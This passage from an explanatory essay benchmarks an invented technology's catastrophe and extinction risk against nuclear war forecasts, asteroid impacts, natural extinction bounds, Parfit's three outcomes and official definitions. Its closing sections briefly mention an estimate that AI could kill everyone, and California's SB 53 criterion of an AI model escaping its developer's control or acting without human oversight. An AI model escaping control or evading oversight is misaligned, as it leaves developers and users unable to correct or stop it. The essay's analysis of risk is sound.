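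Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that most estimates of nuclear risk rest on intuition. In 2005 the office of the American senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and only 18 chose the most common range, 1–9%. President Kennedy thought the chance of the Soviet Union going to war during the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and one in two, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at no more than 1 in 100. Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism ranged from less than 1% in ten years to 20% a year, or about 90% over a decade. Scouras also found that individual guesses tend to be either 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition on this subject is coarse.

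The tournament avoided some of these faults, because it defined the event precisely and its forecasters wrote down their reasons. But careful questions can't make up for the missing evidence, and it will be a long time before anyone can score the forecasts for 2100. The table converts the estimates to yearly rates. It includes an estimate from *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, whose forecasters thought the risk in 2022 was about the same as the yearly risk during the Cold War.

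| Estimate | Outcome | Chance over the period | Yearly chance, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey | A nuclear attack anywhere | 20% in ten years | 22,000 |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | A full-scale nuclear war begins | 0.35% in 2022 | 3,500 |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | At least 10 million dead | 5% by 2045 | 2,500 |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million dead | 1% by 2045 | 500 |
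| Tournament, specialists | More than 10% of humanity dead | 8% by 2100 | 1,100 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dead | 4% by 2100 | 500 |
| Tournament, specialists | Fewer than 5,000 people left, or none | 0.55% by 2100 | 70 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left, or none | 0.074% by 2100 | 9.5 |
| Ord | Extinction or permanent collapse | 0.1% by 2120 | 10 |
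| Pamlin and Armstrong | "Infinite impact" | 0.005% by 2115 | 0.5 |

### Which benchmarks the technology passes

The next table compares the technology with the forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe killing 10% of humanity and with the asteroid impact rates. A chance "passes" if it is lower than the benchmark's.

| Benchmark | Yearly chance, in a million | 10% disaster (100 in a million) | Extinction (0.1 in a million) |
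|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills 10% of humanity | 500–1,100 | Passes, 5 to 11 times lower | Passes |
| One-kilometre asteroid, long-run rate | 1.3–1.8 | Fails, 57 to 75 times higher | Passes |
| One-kilometre asteroid, undiscovered ones only | 0.08–0.2 | Fails, 500 to 1,200 times higher | Too close to call |
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | 0.002–0.004 | Fails, 25,000 to 50,000 times higher | Fails, 25 to 50 times higher |

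A company selling the technology could truthfully say it is at most one-fifth as likely as nuclear war to cause a global catastrophe. An opponent could just as truthfully say it is at least 25 times as likely to wipe out humanity as the kind of asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Several of the results in the table mean little because the two disasters being compared differ too much in severity. The technology's extinction risk passes against the one-kilometre asteroid only if one ignores the billions who would survive the impact. Comparing that asteroid with the 10% disaster is fair only if the impact would kill about 800 million people, which a strike on a forest might do but one in mid-ocean probably would not. The ten-kilometre asteroid is a reasonable match for extinction, though some people would probably survive it, which makes the technology look slightly better than it should.

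The nuclear comparison has the opposite weakness, because the outcomes match but the probability is a guess. The technology would fail the test if the true chance of such a war were less than a fifth of the superforecasters' figure, and an error of that size would not be surprising given the spread that Scouras found. Passing the test is also a weak recommendation, because the technology's risk would be added to that of nuclear war. On the superforecasters' figure, it would raise the total chance of losing 10% of humanity by a fifth.

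The order is the same for expected deaths. A nuclear war that kills 10% of humanity accounts for at least 410,000 expected deaths a year on the superforecasters' figure and 900,000 on the specialists'. The technology accounts for about 83,000. Impacts by asteroids about two kilometres or more across account for roughly 600, if each impact kills a quarter of humanity.

For extinction alone, the verdict depends on which estimate for nuclear war is used. The technology's chance of causing extinction is about a hundredth of Ord's estimate for nuclear war and a fifth of Pamlin and Armstrong's, but 17,000 times Grilo's estimate of six in a trillion. Scouras would not accept nuclear war as a benchmark for extinction, because he sees "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth.

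### The natural risk of extinction

Asteroids are only one of the natural dangers that could end the human species, and some of the others may be unknown. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided having to list them by asking how high the total could be, given how long humans have lasted. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is

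P = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat as a likely upper limit, the chance would be one in ten. The same calculation for the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the likely limit to one in 870,000 a year, or 1.15 in a million.

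People can do this calculation only because their ancestors survived, which biases the result in the same way that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the safety case for colliders. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways early humans might have become capable of science. If the change could have come by chance at any time, the bias weakens the 200,000-year limits by less than a factor of two. This is because, in a world with a very high extinction rate, the few species that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, and those scientists would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if a species must wait a long, fixed time before it can do science, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

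The technology's chance of causing extinction is less than a tenth of the lowest of these limits. This should offer little reassurance, because the limits are upper bounds, like those for strangelets, and the true natural risk could be far smaller. A risk equal to the lowest limit would also mean about 9,400 expected deaths a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also stress that their reasoning, based on humanity's 200,000 years of survival, gives no guarantee about dangers that earlier humans never faced. But it can be used to compare new dangers with old ones. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the yearly chance of extinction or near-extinction from nuclear weapons at about 70 in a million, some 60 times the lowest limit for all natural causes together. If they are even roughly right, natural risk is a very strict benchmark for human technology.

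### Parfit's three outcomes

Counting expected deaths makes extinction ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that extinction is far worse than its death toll suggests. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history could still lie ahead, and only the war that kills everyone is certain to prevent it.

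Let K be how bad extinction is, measured in multiples of the loss of everyone now alive. Moving from peace to the 99% war is a loss of 0.99. If the survivors recover fully, moving from there to extinction adds a further loss of K − 0.99. Parfit's ranking is therefore correct whenever K is greater than 1.98, a much weaker condition than his billion years might suggest.

The invented technology needs a larger K before its small chance of extinction matters more than its larger chance of killing 10%. The expected harm from extinction is 820K a year, compared with 82,000 for the 10% disaster, so extinction weighs more when

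820K > 82,000, or K > 100

One way to estimate K is to count the people who would otherwise have lived. If the population stays at 8.2 billion and each person lives 80 years, another 8.2 billion people are born every 80 years. On those assumptions, K reaches 100 if humanity would otherwise have lasted about another 7,900 years. Kent supposed that ten billion people would be alive at a time for a billion years. With 80-year lives, that would make K about 15 million.

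Ord, however, put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. If that risk never fell, humanity could expect to last only about 550 more years, enough for seven more populations, and K would be about 8. Parfit's ranking would still hold, but the 10% disaster would remain the technology's greater harm. People who give extinction an enormous weight are therefore assuming that existential risk will fall.

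#### Objections to counting future people

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On this view, people who are never conceived lose nothing, so K is close to 1, and the second war is worse than the first by little more than the extra 1% of deaths. Extinction would then account for about 1% of the technology's expected harm.

Parfit answered views of this kind with what is now called the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. A policy that left the world miserable in 300 years might harm nobody in particular, since the people living then would not have existed without it. Most people still think such a policy would be wrong, so harm to particular people can't be the whole of morality. That is a strong reason to care how future people fare, but it doesn't establish that an empty future would be a loss,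 and Parfit's comparison depends on that claim.

Economists often give benefits less weight the later they come. If future lives lose 1% of their weight each year, the whole future is worth about 100 years of the present, and K is about 2.25. That is just enough for Parfit's ranking but far below 100. Parfit rejected this discounting because he thought a death matters just as much if it happens later. Uncertainty about whether the future will exist is a better reason to give it less weight, and the calculation with Ord's figure already includes that uncertainty.

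Parfit's argument also depends on the future being good. Someone who expects later centuries to contain more misery than happiness would give K a value below 1, or even below zero. Few people hold that view confidently, but anyone who gives it some probability should lower their average for K.

### How much depends on recovery

Another objection to Parfit's comparison is that the survivors of the 99% war might never rebuild. If permanent collapse is as bad as extinction, and the war had at least an even chance of causing it, the step from peace to the 99% war would be worse than the step from that war to extinction, however long the future might have been.

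The same reasoning has a surprisingly large effect on the invented technology. Let r be the probability that the 10% disaster leads to a permanent collapse. The technology's total yearly chance of ending humanity's long-term prospects is then

10^-7 + 10^-4 × r

The two terms are equal when r is one in 1,000. If the 10% disaster leads to permanent collapse more often than that, it poses more long-term risk than the chance of outright extinction does. When r is 1%, it poses ten times as much.

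Below one in 1,000, the chance of collapse still raises the value of K at which extinction matters more than the 10% disaster, to about

K > 100 / (1 − 1,000r)

For example, if r is one in 2,000, K must exceed 200. Once r reaches one in 1,000, no value of K is large enough. Someone can therefore care about the distant future as much as Parfit did and still conclude that preventing the 10% disaster is more important.

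One in 1,000 may be too high for some disasters. Europe's states outlasted the Black Death, and Rodriguez doubts that even losing half the world's people would cause a worldwide collapse if the infrastructure survived. A disaster that killed 10% by wrecking power grids and harvests everywhere would be much more dangerous than a pandemic with the same toll. In either case, the evidence on recovery is not enough to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 100. Dismissing the long-term effects of the 10% disaster means claiming to be more than 99.9% sure that civilisation would recover.

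The threshold also depends on how bad a permanent collapse would be. If humanity survived for another million years in small farming societies, a great many people would still live, and some would live well. If such a collapse is half as bad as extinction, the threshold for r doubles to one in 500.

Allowing for collapse changes the comparison with asteroids more than the comparison with nuclear war. At an r of 1%, the technology's long-term risk rises from 0.1 to 1.1 in a million a year, which is 275 to 550 times the rate of ten-kilometre impacts rather than 25 to 50 times. A nuclear war that killed 10% of humanity would have at least the same chance of causing collapse, since it would also leave ruined cities and enemies. Its long-term risk would be at least 5 to 11 in a million a year, still well above the technology's.

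### Official yardsticks

Governments and public bodies also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe, and their definitions vary even more than the benchmarks above.

#### RAND's six hazards

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* quotes the law, which defines an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" across the world. The imaginary technology would meet both definitions, but so would one a million times safer, because neither specifies a number of deaths or a probability.

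*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND produced for the Department of Homeland Security, covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, it summarises the likelihood and consequences "where feasible", the causes, the uncertainties and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. The last item is useful for a benchmark because a technology that passes against today's risk of nuclear war might fail after a successful round of disarmament, without having become any more dangerous. The asteroid benchmark avoids this problem because the rate of impacts will be the same in ten years' time.

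#### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet published a list of 17 threats to human health this century. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that it put two of them in a separate category because of their "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely before 2100. It also excluded "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and their dangers are too uncertain to measure.

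The commission measured the other 15 threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Every threat on the list could cause more than a billion avoidable DALYs between 2025 and 2100, the equivalent of two Covid-19 pandemics. Obesity came first, with 23.1 billion. Anderson (2026) explains in *Is The World Ending?* that these figures are the gap between the best and worst plausible futures in the commission's models. The commission deliberately defined threats broadly, so its list includes obesity and poor education as well as nuclear war.

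Suppose that each death from the invented technology costs 40 years of healthy life. Its expected toll over 75 years is then about 6.2 million deaths, or 250 million DALYs, which is half the toll of the Covid-19 pandemic and a quarter of the list's threshold. But if the 10% disaster happened, it would cost about 33 billion DALYs, well above the figure for obesity. The technology would therefore miss the list if judged by its average toll, but rank near the top if judged by a worst plausible future that included the disaster. An average describes the harm from obesity, which affects people every year, much better than it describes the harm from a technology that will most likely hurt nobody.

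The technology's chance of causing extinction is also hard to place on the commission's scale. Over 75 years, it is 0.00075%. That is about a hundredth of the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, which the commission put in its top category, but 25 to 50 times the chance of a ten-kilometre impact, which the commission ignored.

According to Anderson, the commission's ranking relied on the 2022 tournament, so it is not independent evidence about the chance of extinction. Some of the tournament's forecasts may also be out of date. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, over three times what the tournament's AI specialists gave for the whole period to 2100. The commission and Scouras disagree about whether nuclear war could cause extinction. Forecasters who put the chance of that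 below one in 1,000 are closer to Scouras's view than the commission's label suggests.

#### California's threshold for AI

California's SB 53, which has regulated the most advanced AI models since January 2026, sets a far lower bar. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

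The 10% disaster would kill 16 million times as many people as this threshold requires. If the invented technology were an advanced AI model that could cause the disaster in one of these ways, the disaster would be severe enough to qualify. It might not be likely enough, because the law doesn't define "material" numerically, and lawyers could argue about whether one in 10,000 a year is sufficient.

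California's threshold of 50 casualties is far below a global catastrophe, but it is reasonable for a duty to look for danger. Large developers have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a model does not become illegal merely because it poses one. A company that told the public its model posed no "catastrophic risk" in California's sense would be making a much stronger claim than one that used the term as Congress did.
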